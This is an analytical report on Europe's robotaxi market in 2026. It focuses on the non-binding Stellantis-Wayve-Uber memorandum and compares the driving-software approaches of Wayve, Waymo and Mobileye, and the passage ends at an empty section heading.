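# Europe's robotaxi race in 2026 and the position of Wayve and Stellantis

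## What is a robotaxi, and who was competing in Europe in mid-2026?

A robotaxi is a self-driving car that passengers hail with an app. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the best-known service in American cities. Baidu, Pony.ai and other Chinese companies run large fleets in China. *Robotaxis are coming to Europe*, a June 2026 Euronews article by Katanich, cites an International Energy Agency figure of around 8,000 robotaxis in the United States and China, after the number more than doubled in a year.

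Europe had very few robotaxis. In May 2026 the Institute for Mobility at the University of St. Gallen wrote in its *IMO Mobileye Robotaxi Report 2026* that people could hardly use a self-driving car on European public roads. That was starting to change. In Zagreb about ten cars had been taking paying passengers since April. In June the ride-hailing company Uber and Wayve, a British start-up that writes driving software, opened a public waiting list for rides in London, and in July Volkswagen began carrying passengers in Hamburg. All of these services started, or planned to start, with a trained person in the driver's seat. The companies and the press still called the cars robotaxis, so it helps to distinguish what the software is meant to do alone from what it was actually doing.

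### Levels of automation

Engineers grade automated driving from 0 to 5 on a scale published by the standards body SAE International. The grade depends on what the human still has to do, not on how well the car drives.

At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road constantly and remains responsible. BMW's current assisted-driving systems work this way. Carmakers also advertise more capable versions under the industry labels "Level 2+" and "Level 2++". The latter is usually hands-free, but the driver is still responsible in both. At Level 3, the driver may look away under certain conditions but has to take over when prompted. BMW sold such an "eyes off" function as Personal Pilot, but paused it on its flagship models because costs soared and few customers wanted it, according to Lahiri in *The challenges companies face to launch robotaxis in Europe*.

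A Level 4 car drives itself within stated limits of place and conditions, without needing a human ready to take over. If it meets something it cannot handle, it must bring itself to a safe stop. Waymo's American service is the standard example. According to the Institute for Mobility, it sold more than 500,000 rides a week in ten cities in March 2026. A Level 5 car would have no such limits, and nobody in the European race offers one.

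Those limits make up the system's operating domain, meaning the area, roads, speeds and weather in which it may drive. German law allows Level 4 vehicles only within a fixed operating area, according to *Das Rennen ist in vollem Gang* (2026) in the fleet magazine Autoflotte. One Level 4 service can therefore cover a whole city while another covers a single road to the airport.

### Supervised and driverless trips

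An automation level describes what a system is designed to do, so a Level 4 car may still have someone behind the wheel. Companies that develop Level 4 software usually begin with a safety driver, a trained person who watches the software and can take control at any moment. The news agency AFP, in The News' *Europe opening up to self-driving taxis* (2026), described safety drivers as being on board with their hands in their laps. They should become unnecessary in German trials after about two years, according to the inspection company TÜV Nord in *Are things finally on the move?* (2026). In this report, a trip is driverless only when the driver's seat is empty.

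Supervised and driverless trips can feel much the same to a passenger, but they provide very different evidence about the software. A supervised fleet's accident record reflects both the software and the safety drivers who correct it, so a clean record does not show how the software would have performed alone. To judge that, an outsider would want to know how often the safety drivers intervened, which companies do not always publish. Pony.ai's release *Pony.ai and Verne Kick Off Fully Driverless Robotaxi Test Rides in Zagreb* (2026) reports that its Zagreb fleet had covered more than 200,000 kilometres and completed several thousand customer rides, with an average passenger rating of 4.7 out of 5, but it does not give the number of interventions.

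There is also the plain matter of wages. A supervised robotaxi still needs one employee per car, like any other taxi.

### Four jobs

A robotaxi service involves building the cars; writing the driving software; owning, charging, cleaning and repairing the fleet; and finding riders. A single company could do all of this, but in Europe the work is mostly split between companies.

The division of roles is clearest in Zagreb, where the Chinese carmaker BAIC builds the cars, Pony.ai supplies the software, and the Croatian company Verne owns and runs the fleet (Indian Autos Blog, *Europe's First Robotaxi Service Launched in Croatia*, 2026). Riders book through Verne's app, and the partners planned to add Uber's soon after the launch (The Next Web, 2026).

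Elsewhere, the carmakers include Volkswagen and Ford. Volkswagen's electric van, the ID. Buzz AD, operates in Hamburg, and Wayve uses Ford's Mustang Mach-E in London. According to the trade site All About Industries, Zeekr and Hyundai supply Waymo, and the shuttle maker Holon supplies Uber's competitor Lyft. The site also lists Stellantis, the group behind Peugeot, Fiat and Opel, which provides a Peugeot e-Traveller van for Pony.ai's software.

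Waymo, Wayve, Baidu (under the name Apollo Go), Pony.ai, WeRide and Momenta write driving software; the last four are Chinese. Uber, Lyft and the Estonian company Bolt bring in riders. Fleet operators, which keep the cars charged, get much less attention than either group. Verne operates a fleet in Zagreb. In Denmark, the car-sharing company GreenMobility is to contribute its experience of running fleets to a WeRide service planned for the first half of 2027, according to *Technologie für autonom fahrende Taxis aus China kommt auf den europäischen Markt* (王, 2026).

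Two competitors do more of the work in-house. Volkswagen builds the Hamburg vehicles, and its subsidiary MOIA runs the service. Waymo writes its own software and uses it to run its own ride-hailing service.

The word "race" is a little misleading because developing the software, supplying the vehicles and finding the riders are separate jobs, often done by different companies. Uber works with Wayve in London, Pony.ai in Zagreb, WeRide in Madrid and Momenta in Munich. Stellantis signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding with Wayve and Uber in June 2026, but it also works with Pony.ai, one of Wayve's direct competitors. If one developer's software disappoints, Uber can send riders to another's cars and Stellantis can sell vans to another developer, but Wayve has no similar fallback because it sells the software itself.

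### The field in July 2026

The table below lists the services and announced trials as of the end of July. Most rows are based on Katanich and on AFP's 8 June report in The News. Lahiri reported the Hamburg pilot, 王 reported the start of Baidu's London tests, and Momenta (2025) announced the Munich testing in September 2025. A dash marks a detail that neither Katanich nor AFP gives. "Expected" entries are based on AFP's statement that European regulations require a safety driver.

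| City or country | Companies | Vehicles | Passengers carried? | Safety driver aboard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zagreb | Verne, Pony.ai, Uber | About 10 Arcfox Alpha T5 | Yes, paying, since 8 April | Yes |
| Hamburg | MOIA (Volkswagen) | ID. Buzz AD | Yes, pilot since July | Yes |
| London | Wayve, Uber | Ford Mustang Mach-E | Waiting list open, rides due in summer | Yes |
| London | Waymo | – | No, service planned for late 2026 | Service planned without one |
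| London | Baidu, Lyft | Apollo Go RT6 | No, tests since 28 July | Yes |
| Madrid | WeRide, Uber | – | No, trial announced | Expected |
| Munich | Momenta, Uber | – | No, tests planned for 2026 | Expected |
| Eastern Switzerland | Baidu, Swiss Post | – | Pilot programme, – | – |
| Luxembourg | Stellantis, Pony.ai | Peugeot e-Traveller | No, trial planned | Expected |

No row in the table describes a driverless service in operation. Even the Zagreb service, which was commercial in that people paid for rides, was not open to everyone in the city. Pony.ai's announcement, *Pony.ai Advances Global Deployment with Launch of Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service* (2026), invited members of the public to book and pay, but an AFP reporter who tried the service a month later found ten cars serving a select number of customers, according to The Star's *Europe's first commercial robotaxi service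 rolls out in Croatia* (2026).

By December 2026 at least three rows had changed. Driverless test rides for invited passengers began in Zagreb on 10 September. Uber and Momenta began free rides with a safety driver in northern Munich on 18 November, as Abendzeitung reported in *München wird zum europäischen Robotaxi-Testfeld* (2026). Baidu and Lyft, which in June still spoke of a London launch within the year, postponed public rides to 2027. Waymo had also added Munich to its plans in August. It said staff would drive the cars by hand at first, and it aims to open a driverless service to everyone by the end of 2027, according to WinFuture's *Waymo bestätigt Expansion nach München* (2026).

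The Zagreb change also means that the European requirement for safety drivers, which AFP reported in June, cannot have been as absolute as it sounded. Pony.ai and Verne ran the September rides with the approvals that Croatia requires for such tests.

### How the press told it

On 24 June AFP described companies competing for the robotaxi market in London, in a report that The Star published as *Race for robotaxi market arrives in London*. AFP reported that Wayve and Uber were trying to beat Waymo, with Baidu and Lyft behind them, and that Britain was ahead of the European Union because its government had sped up its rulemaking. London's streets made the task harder. Kaity Fischer of Wayve told AFP that the city has 20 times as much road construction as San Francisco and ten times as many vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

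AFP also quoted Steve McNamara, the head of London's taxi association, who called robotaxis "a solution to a problem that doesn't exist" and predicted that they would wait endlessly for the road to clear. AFP reported that Wayve's car responded smoothly and braked where it had to, but this is weak evidence against his prediction because it was one ride in the company's own demonstration. Waymo claims 13 times fewer serious accidents than human drivers, but the figure is its own, and its experience of carrying passengers comes from American streets. AFP described a race to offer the first paid ride, which Wayve planned to do with a human operator aboard, so winning it would not show which company could run the service without one.

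A month later, on 24 July, Euronews published Lahiri's article on the obstacles. It focused instead on Volkswagen, BMW and Mercedes-Benz, and on why they struggled when Chinese companies did not. Lahiri blames slow regulation, expensive hardware, compulsory safety monitors, customers who will not pay extra for limited automation, and good public transport. China, by contrast, has state support, a cheap supply chain for electric cars and a public more willing to ride in robotaxis. China paused licensing after robotaxis disrupted traffic in Wuhan in April, but permits were returning by July.

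BMW's trouble selling an "eyes off" option to private buyers is weak evidence about robotaxis, because a taxi passenger does not buy the car. Cost also matters to fleet owners, but Lahiri gives no figures for it.

The point about regulation is stronger, but it should distinguish testing from regular service. Lahiri writes that German and European rules require a safety monitor during public tests, and infers that Volkswagen is unlikely to get driverless certification before 2027. Kizilirmak (2026) points out in *Robotaxis in Deutschland* that Germany already allows robotaxis in principle. Volkswagen still lacked approval for its own vehicles, which takes time and evidence to get.

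Industriemagazin's *Fahrerlose Robotaxis*, published in Austria on 6 August, calls Europe's old cities the biggest hurdle for driverless taxis in its headline. It describes the continent as the industry's hardest test because of its narrow streets, strict rules and unsettled questions of liability.

That is plausible, but nobody had properly tested it by the end of the year. The driverless rides in Zagreb followed a 22-kilometre route between Verne's headquarters, a business district and the airport, which was unlikely to include medieval lanes. London's streets test the idea better, but a safety driver who takes over in difficult moments hides the failures that would confirm it.

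By mid-September the tone had changed. Euronews' *From Madrid to Zagreb, Europe's autonomous vehicles are multiplying* (2026) described a wave of approvals and regulators moving faster than expected. Its two leading examples were Tesla's FSD, which is driver assistance for private cars, and driverless lorries running between warehouses of the supermarket chain Lidl, so neither example was a taxi service.

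## What have Stellantis, Wayve and Uber agreed to do?

On 17 June 2026, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, and Stellantis's chief engineering and technology officer, Ned Curic, announced at a transport industry conference in London that their companies would work together on robotaxis. The companies had chosen Uber to offer the rides on its app, according to the conference's organiser, MOVE.

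Stellantis, Wayve and Uber have signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding (MoU), a statement of what they intend to do. The first sentence of their joint press release says they will "jointly explore" the development and deployment of Level 4 robotaxis (Stellantis, 2026). This is more cautious than the headline, which is about scaling robotaxis globally, and the release mentions the MoU only in its last paragraph.

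### The terms of the memorandum

Stellantis is to design, engineer and manufacture the vehicles using what it calls L4-Ready Platforms, which are vehicle bases built with the sensors and backup systems a Level 4 car needs. Wayve is to supply the driving software, a neural network that it trains as a whole and that should work in a new city without a detailed map. Uber is to put the cars on its app and help expand the service to more markets.

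That covers three of the four jobs in a robotaxi service. The release is vaguer about the fourth, owning and maintaining the fleet, and says only that Uber "will deploy" the vehicles on its network. In February, Wayve announced that Uber would own and operate the fleets that run on Wayve's software. If the same arrangement applies here, Uber would have to buy the cars from Stellantis.

The companies plan to work together on vehicle integration, testing, validation and deployment. Integration means connecting the software to a particular vehicle's sensors, computers and controls. Validation means gathering evidence that the combination is safe enough to carry people. The release lists the regions as Europe, North America "and beyond", but doesn't name a country.

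The memorandum also sets a framework for later agreements on technology development, licensing, production and vehicle procurement. The release does not explain what these would contain. A development contract would probably settle who pays for the engineering, and a licence would set what Wayve charges for its software. A production contract would probably cover what Stellantis builds and when, and a procurement contract would cover how many vehicles somebody buys. The companies therefore still have to negotiate nearly everything that would turn the plan into a business. Each company also remains free to pursue other collaborations in autonomous driving, and all three have done so.

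The release does not specify a vehicle model, volume, price, launch city or start date, or whether the first cars would carry a safety driver. It uses "driverless" only as a plain-language term for Level 4.

The release mentions that Wayve and Uber plan to offer rides in London, Tokyo and ten other cities, starting in 2026, but this is part of an existing partnership that the new one builds on. Autocar's *Stellantis priming robotaxi-ready versions of One and van platforms* reported that under the new deal Stellantis would supply vehicles for trials in ten cities, including London, from 2026. Nothing in the release supports that, and Wayve uses Fords in London, so Autocar seems to have merged the two plans.

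### The earlier deals

Stellantis was already a shareholder in Wayve. In February 2026, Wayve announced that it had raised $1.2 billion at a valuation of $8.6 billion, including the new money (Wayve, 2026). The investment firms Eclipse, Balderton and SoftBank Vision Fund 2 led the round. Microsoft, Nvidia, Uber and the carmakers Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis also took part.

The headline figure in that announcement was $1.5 billion because Wayve included further money that Uber will invest as the companies reach certain milestones. The difference suggests that about $300 million depends on those milestones, although Wayve does not list Uber's conditional share separately or say what the milestones are. The money is meant to expand robotaxi services that use Wayve's software, so Wayve presumably receives it only as those services progress.

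Wayve and Uber had announced their plan for public trials in London in 2025. By February 2026 they were talking about more than ten markets worldwide, and by June about London, Tokyo and ten others. Wayve does not make cars, so the plan relies on what it calls "L4-capable vehicles from participating automakers". Nissan is the carmaker in the Tokyo project. In 2025 it also signed what Wayve describes as a definitive production partnership to put Wayve's software into Nissan's ProPILOT driver-assistance systems from fiscal year 2027. Stellantis would also supply vehicles for this expansion, on much looser terms than Nissan's.

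Stellantis and Wayve have a separate agreement for cars that people buy for themselves. The companies announced it on 21 May 2026, on the sidelines of Stellantis's investor day, according to Claims Journal's *Stellantis, Wayve Target 2028 Driver-Assist Launch* (2026). They plan to add Wayve's software to STLA AutoDrive, Stellantis's driver-assistance system, to provide door-to-door Level 2++ driving on motorways and in cities. Stellantis plans the first vehicle for North America in 2028. Kendall said in the announcement that the two teams had built a working prototype in less than two months.

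Two months is quick, and it is decent evidence that Wayve's software can move to an unfamiliar vehicle without years of engineering. Because the car was supervised, this doesn't show that the software can drive without a human.

Reuters reported in August 2025, citing people familiar with the programme, that Stellantis had shelved its own Level 3 system because of cost, technical difficulty and doubts about demand. Stellantis replied that the technology was ready but demand was limited. The company's later plans fit the report. Stellantis' product overview, *Technology & Software*, lists supervised hands-free driving and robotaxi platforms but no Level 3 function in between. Stellantis also says there that it will concentrate on hardware design, vehicle integration, motion control and the driver's interface, and rely on partners for tasks such as sensing and perception.

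In October 2026, the chief executive of Stellantis expected the partnership with Wayve to make Level 2++ cheaper and quicker to develop, according to *Stellantis et Wayve* (Tessier, 2026). Stellantis therefore has a reason to work with Wayve apart from robotaxis, and the Level 2++ project could go ahead even if the robotaxi plan failed.

### What an L4-Ready Platform is

A driverless car needs backup hardware that an ordinary car can do without. If the power assistance for the brakes or steering fails in an ordinary car, the driver can still push the pedal or turn the wheel with more force. A driverless car needs a second way to brake and steer, a second electricity supply for both, and enough spare computing to bring itself to a safe stop when the main computer fails. Engineers call this redundancy. It is awkward to add to a finished car, which is why a carmaker might want to design it into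 the base.

Stellantis says its "L4-Ready" platforms have the hardware for self-driving, but describes it only in general terms. The June release mentions built-in sensor suites and the "safety and redundancy" that a heavily used robotaxi requires. Auto Innovations' *Stellantis and Bolt Partner on Level 4 Autonomous Vans* describes high-performance computing, advanced sensors and redundant systems. Stellantis does not appear to have published how many cameras, radars or laser scanners a vehicle carries, or which parts of the braking, steering and power supply it duplicates. Without those details, outsiders cannot check how ready the platforms are for Level 4 driving.

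One base Stellantis has in mind for its robotaxis is the medium-sized van it calls K0 internally, or eK0 in its electric form. According to Van Reviewer's *Stellantis teams with Nvidia, Uber and Foxconn on new robotaxi push*, this van underlies the Citroën Dispatch, Peugeot Expert, Fiat Scudo and Vauxhall Vivaro. The Peugeot e-Traveller, which Stellantis uses for its robotaxi tests, is a passenger version of the same van. In an October 2025 release, Stellantis said its commercial vehicles could serve as anything from compact robotaxis to vans for up to eight people.

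The other base is STLA One, a new platform for small to fairly large cars. Auto Express' *Stellantis STLA One platform revealed as basis for 110 new cars* gives the range as roughly a Vauxhall Corsa to a Peugeot 5008. Stellantis will first use it in 2027, and aims to build more than 30 models and over two million vehicles on it by 2035. Autocar reported that Stellantis considered the needs of robotaxi operators when designing it. If so, a robotaxi could share most of its parts with a family car that Stellantis sells in large numbers, which ought to keep the price down.

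In late 2025, Stellantis's "AV-Ready Platforms" paired the van with a small-car platform called STLA Small. By mid-2026, Stellantis had changed the name to L4-Ready and replaced STLA Small with the newer STLA One. The van is already on sale, but the first ordinary car on STLA One is not due until 2027, so the van seems likelier for any early tests with Wayve. Stellantis has not said which it will use.

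S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Stellantis showcases 5G satellite connectivity and L4-Ready Platform at MOVE 2026* listed an L4-Ready robotaxi among the exhibits Stellantis planned for the June conference. Displaying a vehicle shows that Stellantis has a design, but not that the vehicle drives itself, whether with Wayve's software or another company's.

### The other robotaxi partners of Stellantis

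Stellantis had already signed a robotaxi MoU with Uber, the chipmaker Nvidia and the electronics manufacturer Foxconn in October 2025, before its memorandum with Wayve and Uber. According to Van Reviewer, Stellantis builds the vehicles, Nvidia provides the computing hardware and the Level 4 driving software, Foxconn helps with hardware and systems integration, and Uber runs the service. Uber expects to start with 5,000 vehicles in the United States, and production is due to begin in 2028.

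Five thousand vehicles would be a large fleet by 2026 standards, though the figure is an expectation, not an order. The plan still includes a number, a country and a production year, none of which appear in the later announcement with Wayve.

Pony.ai is the furthest along of Stellantis's software partners in Europe. The two companies signed a memorandum, also non-binding, in October 2025 (Awan, 2025, *Stellantis and Pony.ai to co-develop and test Level 4 AVs in Europe*). They planned to start road-testing vehicles based on the electric e-Traveller in Luxembourg within months and to expand to other European cities from 2026.

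According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, Bolt formed a partnership with Stellantis in December 2025, when Bolt's founder, Markus Villig, repeated an ambition to have 100,000 autonomous vehicles on its platform by 2035. The target covers vehicles of every make, and Stellantis has not committed to building them. On 9 June 2026, eight days before the Wayve announcement, Stellantis, Bolt and Pony.ai presented a joint pilot in Luxembourg. electrive's *Stellantis tests autonomous ride-hailing service in Luxembourg* (2026) describes the pilot as a merger of three earlier two-way partnerships.

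The electrive article also says that the partners "have launched" the pilot, but in its release on the Luxembourg programme, Stellantis (2026) says they are "actively preparing" it. Stellantis will contribute a medium-sized van and Pony.ai the seventh generation of its driving system. The partners will test the software, the link to Bolt's app, fleet operations and coordination with regulators. They hope to be ready for trips without a safety driver by the end of the programme, but give no end date.

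Stellantis's Luxembourg project with Pony.ai gives a rough idea of how long this could take. Pony.ai already ran commercial robotaxis in China when it signed with Stellantis, yet the two companies took almost eight months to go from a memorandum to preparing a pilot. At the same speed, Stellantis and Wayve would reach that stage in about February 2027. One case is weak evidence for a forecast, but it makes the lack of a joint robotaxi test by the end of 2026 unsurprising.

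In a newer plan for Paris, Stellantis, Bolt and the Métropole du Grand Paris, the authority for Paris and its surrounding municipalities, announced on 23 October 2026 that they had submitted a proposal for a trial to a European Commission programme for autonomous driving in cities. According to their release, carried in WebWire's *Métropole du Grand Paris, Bolt and Stellantis, together, aim to bring autonomous*, they want to begin in 2028 in up to five municipalities north-west of Paris and to reach about 30 municipalities with a commercial service by 2030, if the authorities approve. The release names Pony.ai as a "potential provider" of the software.

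| Announced | Partners of Stellantis | Driving software | Vehicle | Stated plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pony.ai | Pony.ai | Peugeot e-Traveller | Tests in Luxembourg, then other European cities from 2026 |
| October 2025 | Nvidia, Uber, Foxconn | Nvidia | AV-Ready Platforms | 5,000 vehicles in the US at first, production from 2028 |
| June 2026 | Bolt, Pony.ai | Pony.ai | Medium-sized van | Pilot in Luxembourg |
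| June 2026 | Wayve, Uber | Wayve | L4-Ready, model not named | Services in Europe, North America "and beyond" |
| October 2026 | Wayve, Nvidia, French government | Wayve | L4-Ready, model not named | Deployment in France, faster rollout across the EU |
| October 2026 | Bolt, Greater Paris | Possibly Pony.ai | L4-Ready, model not named | Trials from 2028, commercial service by 2030 |

### What has happened since June

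The most substantial follow-up came in Paris on the same day as the Bolt announcement. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's wire report *Stellantis*, Wayve began a collaboration with Stellantis, Nvidia and the French government to bring autonomous vehicles to France and speed up their development across the European Union. Stellantis contributes its L4-Ready Platforms. Wayve's software is to run on Nvidia's Hyperion, a combined design for a vehicle's computers and sensors, with its Halos operating system.

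Reports differ on whether Uber is a partner in this. *Stellantis, Wayve, Nvidia et Uber s'allient pour déployer des véhicules autonomes* (Kapela, 2026) names it as one, and adds that France had until then seemed left out of the big European robotaxi projects. *Wayve, Stellantis and Nvidia team up with France on self-driving cars* (Popa, 2026) lists only Stellantis, Wayve, Nvidia and the French government. Uber may have the same role as in June, as the app on which the cars would eventually appear.

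The French project moves the June plan forward a little by adding a country, a government that might help with permits, and a choice of computing hardware. But it is another declaration of intent, not one of the four kinds of contract planned in the memorandum. The three companies do not appear to have announced any of those contracts by early December 2026.

The vehicles that Stellantis and Wayve have shown in motion belong to the Level 2++ project and are not robotaxis. In early October, *Stellantis fera essayer sa conduite mains libres au public à Turin* (Bouchaala, 2026) reported that members of the public would be able to try supervised door-to-door driving in Turin, in a Fiat 500e and a Maserati Grecale. Three weeks later, the companies presented their progress at an event called Wave by Vento, according to *Stellantis e Wayve, la guida con l'intelligenza artificiale ora è più vicina*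 (Italpress, 2026). A small electric Fiat and a Maserati SUV have little in common mechanically, so using both supports Wayve's claim that its software adapts to different vehicles.

### How committed are the partners?

The memorandum could lead to a supply of cars, which Wayve needs because it plans services in a dozen cities and builds no vehicles. Stellantis owns shares in Wayve, so it gains if Wayve's software succeeds. Its engineers will also be learning to connect that software to Stellantis vehicles anyway, for the 2028 driver-assistance system. That should make a robotaxi version cheaper to attempt than it would be with an unfamiliar supplier, and is probably the best reason to expect the agreement to produce something.

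But Stellantis seems to want to sell vehicles to any company with working software. Its technology overview describes a "multi-partner ecosystem" in which it fits its partners' driving systems to shared vehicle bases. The hardware suits this approach, because Nvidia's Hyperion design is part of the 2025 plan with Uber and Foxconn, the French project with Wayve, and the proposed Paris trial with Pony.ai. If Stellantis can build one van around one set of computers and sensors, changing the software supplier becomes much easier. On 23 October it announced projects in the same country with two rival developers.

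Uber's partnerships are spread at least as widely. InsideEVs' *Uber, Stellantis, And Wayve Want To Blanket The World In Robotaxis* says Uber seemed to have spent the past year joining every major robotaxi effort it could. Alvarez (2026), in *Stellantis, Wayve, and Uber partner to develop and deploy L4 robotaxis globally*, describes the deal as another addition to Uber's "ever-lengthening list of autonomy partners". This scepticism is fair but incomplete, because Uber has also invested in Wayve and promised more money if certain conditions are met.

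A more specific difficulty for Wayve is that Uber and Stellantis can work together without it. Under their 2025 plan, Stellantis would supply Uber with robotaxis that run Nvidia's software. That plan starts in the United States, so it does not compete directly with a Wayve service in Europe, but the June memorandum also names North America. Wayve would have to offer something better or cheaper than the software its own partners already plan to use. One of those partners is also its investor and hardware supplier.

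Public evidence suggests that Stellantis is serious about building robotaxis but much less committed to any one software supplier. Wayve has alternatives too, and its production deal with Nissan is firmer than any robotaxi agreement it has signed with Stellantis.

An order from Uber would be stronger evidence of commitment to the agreement than further announcements, since Uber is supposed to own the cars. Uber has little reason to place a large order before Wayve's software can run without a safety driver. Wayve's first chance to demonstrate this to Uber is in London, in cars built by Ford.

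## How does Wayve's driving software differ from Waymo's and Volkswagen's?

Wayve trains a single neural network to turn sensor data into a path for the car, and doesn't use detailed maps. Waymo also relies on large neural networks, but it adds laser scanners, radar and maps. Separate software checks each path before the car follows it. Volkswagen buys the driving system for its ID. Buzz AD from Mobileye, which combines neural networks with mathematical rules about safe distances.

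A hypothetical example of a common London problem helps to compare the three systems. A delivery van is double-parked on a narrow street, blocking the left-hand lane. To pass it, the self-driving car must move into the oncoming lane, where a cyclist is approaching. The car can wait, or go first if it leaves the cyclist enough room. The delivery driver might also step out or pull away. Volkswagen's self-driving van does not run in London, but the companies have published enough to work out roughly what each system would do.

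### Wayve's end-to-end model

Erez Dagan, Wayve's president, told Auto Express that existing systems first build a full description of the car's surroundings and then use another layer to decide how to drive through them. In such a system, one program might label a van as a stationary vehicle and a person on a bike as a cyclist, and another would plan a path from those labels. Engineers can test each program separately, but the planner receives only the labels. If nobody created a label for an open door, the planner cannot allow for a van driver who is about to step out.

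An end-to-end model turns sensor data into a driving path without using a fixed set of labels in between. Camera images and any other sensor readings enter the network as numbers. The early layers turn these into a learned representation, a smaller set of numbers that captures whatever has proved useful for driving. That might include the open door, even though no engineer defined a label for it. Later layers turn the representation into a path for the next few seconds, and the car steers and brakes to follow it. The path might keep the car behind the van until the cyclist has passed and then curve out.

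Engineers typically train such a network on recordings of human driving. For each recorded moment, the network outputs a path. A training program measures how far that path is from the one the human drove, then adjusts the whole network slightly to reduce the difference. After training on enough examples of double-parked vans, the network should make the car wait where people waited. But good drivers rarely get into trouble, so their recordings contain few examples of recovering from it. If the car drifts half a metre too close to a van, the training data barely covers its position, and the network's next path may be worse.

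Wayve collects driving data from its own fleets in London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo, and from carmakers and other companies' fleets, according to its *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025). By February 2026, Wayve said its data came from more than 70 countries. It trains a large "foundation model" on this data, then trains a smaller network to reproduce the large model's behaviour, a process called distillation. The smaller network runs in the car.

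An end-to-end model does not require a particular set of sensors. Shirouzu of Reuters reported in July 2026 that Wayve designs its system to work with a wide array of sensors and chips, whereas Tesla, which also uses an end-to-end model, relies on cameras alone. Wayve needs that flexibility because it wants to sell the same software to several carmakers.

### Training and testing in GAIA

Dangerous versions of the van scene are rare, and nobody can safely stage them with a real cyclist, so Wayve builds world models called GAIA. These networks generate realistic video of a drive and show how the scene changes with the car's actions. The first, from 2023, had nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and Wayve trained it on 4,700 hours of driving in London, according to The Decoder.

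*GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Wayve built the second version using about 25 million two-second clips, or roughly 14,000 hours, from Britain, the United States and Germany. The clips came from three models of car and two types of van, each with five or six cameras.

The system first compresses the video almost 400-fold into a compact numerical form. A network with 8.4 billion parameters then learns to produce new video in that form. During training, it receives a mixture, τx + (1 − τ)ε, where x is compressed real video, ε is random noise and τ is a number between 0 and 1. It learns to predict x − ε, the direction from the noise to the real video. After training, it can start from pure noise and produce realistic video in 50 steps.

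Engineers control the result by specifying the country, the weather, the road layout, the car's speed and turning, and the positions of other road users. They could take real footage of a London street with a parked van, insert the cyclist, and repeat the scene at night or in rain. They could also re-create the scene as a different vehicle's cameras would see it, which would help if Wayve moved from Ford's cars to a Stellantis van.

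Russell and colleagues mainly measured how realistic the video looked, how smoothly things moved, and whether road users appeared where the engineers had put them. These are sensible tests of a video generator, but they do not show that software that can handle a generated street can also handle a real one. In one example, the researchers made the simulated car veer into oncoming traffic, and the oncoming vehicle swerved out of the way, which a real driver might not have managed. If generated drivers and cyclists avoid collisions more often than real ones would, the driving software will look safer than it is.

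Wayve launched GAIA-3, a generative world model, in December 2025 to evaluate driving software. It has 15 billion parameters and ten times as much training data as GAIA-2, according to *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025). Wayve says early studies found that the simulated tests closely mirror real driving, but James gives no figure. The company is also working with the University of Warwick on DriveSafeSim, a government-funded project to validate the use of world models like GAIA-3 in safety evaluation, so researchers were still working out how far to trust such tests when GAIA-3 came out.

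### Waymo's sensors, maps and separate check

Waymo's cars combine cameras with lidar and radar. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to build a 3D picture of the surroundings. Radar measures distance and speed, and works well in poor visibility. At the double-parked van, lidar would measure the width of the gap, radar would measure how fast the cyclist was approaching, and the cameras would pick up the van's hazard lights. A system with only cameras has to estimate distances from images. It can often do this well, but it has no other kind of sensor to check its estimates against.

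The cars also use high-definition maps, detailed 3D surveys of lanes, kerbs and signals that a company prepares before it starts a service. Such a map would give the exact distance between the kerbs and show where the street widens beyond the van, but it would contain nothing about the van itself. Keeping the map up to date also takes considerable work in a city with as many roadworks as London. Kendall expects Wayve to enter new markets faster because it can skip the mapping.

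Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two learned networks that process the sensor data. One combines camera, lidar and radar readings for quick reactions. The other, built with Google's Gemini model, works more slowly and interprets unusual scenes from camera images. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning beside a technically clear lane, and the second network can prompt the car to turn around. It might also recognise that a van will stay where it is for a while because a man is unloading boxes from it.

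Both networks feed a third, which predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths for the car. A separate onboard validation layer then checks the proposed path. If the path would bring the car too close to the cyclist, the layer should reject it and the car should wait. Waymo does not specify the rules this layer applies.

Waymo trains and tests its software in simulation too. Its simulator generates lidar data as well as camera images, while GAIA-2 generates only video. Waymo (2026) has since presented a newer world model for rare and extreme scenes, with a variant that uses less compute for longer scenes.

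Waymo's biggest advantage is probably its data. By December 2025, its cars had driven well over 100 million miles without a human driver, and the company uses their poor manoeuvres from those miles to train the software to drive better. Waymo argues that no amount of simulation or driving with a safety driver can replace this experience. The argument suits Waymo, since few rivals have such data, but it has merit because safety drivers interrupt the software's mistakes.

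### Mobileye's system in the ID. Buzz AD

The ID. Buzz AD also has cameras, lidar and radar. Messe Frankfurt's *How autonomous driving is making headway in cities* (2025) counts 13 cameras. The Institute for Mobility's report *Robotaxis* (2026) describes the rest of the system, based on Mobileye's own material. A "fast" part controls the car continuously and reacts to sudden events, while a "slow" part handles harder situations, such as a junction where the traffic lights have failed and a person is directing traffic.

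Mobileye also uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules that define when driving counts as safe. The basic rule for two road users heading towards each other is that both must be able to stop before they meet.

Suppose the car passes the van at 5 metres per second, takes half a second to respond and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. It travels 2.5 metres before braking and about 3.1 while braking. A cyclist at 6 metres per second who takes a second to respond and brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs 12 metres to stop. Together they need about 18 metres, so the car should not enter the gap unless it can stay at least that far from the cyclist until it is back in its own lane. These values are illustrative, not Mobileye's. Such a rule is appealing because an inspector can read it, dispute the assumed braking and check whether the car followed it.

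A cyclist in Hamburg told Messe Frankfurt about a self-driving van that stood in the left lane, indicated right, stopped repeatedly and held up the cars behind it. David Gölnitz, a spokesman for MOIA, said this "happens all the time", often because of a solid centre line. A human driver might glance ahead and cross the line. Volkswagen's ID. Buzz AD instead stops, sends the control centre a request with several options, and waits for an operator to approve one.

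This keeps the cyclist safe but irritates everyone behind. The rules also have to be adapted to local law. The British Highway Code lets a driver cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear, so engineers bringing the system to London would have to change the rule. Wayve's model would have to learn the difference from British driving data.

### Why "learned" against "hand-coded" is out of date

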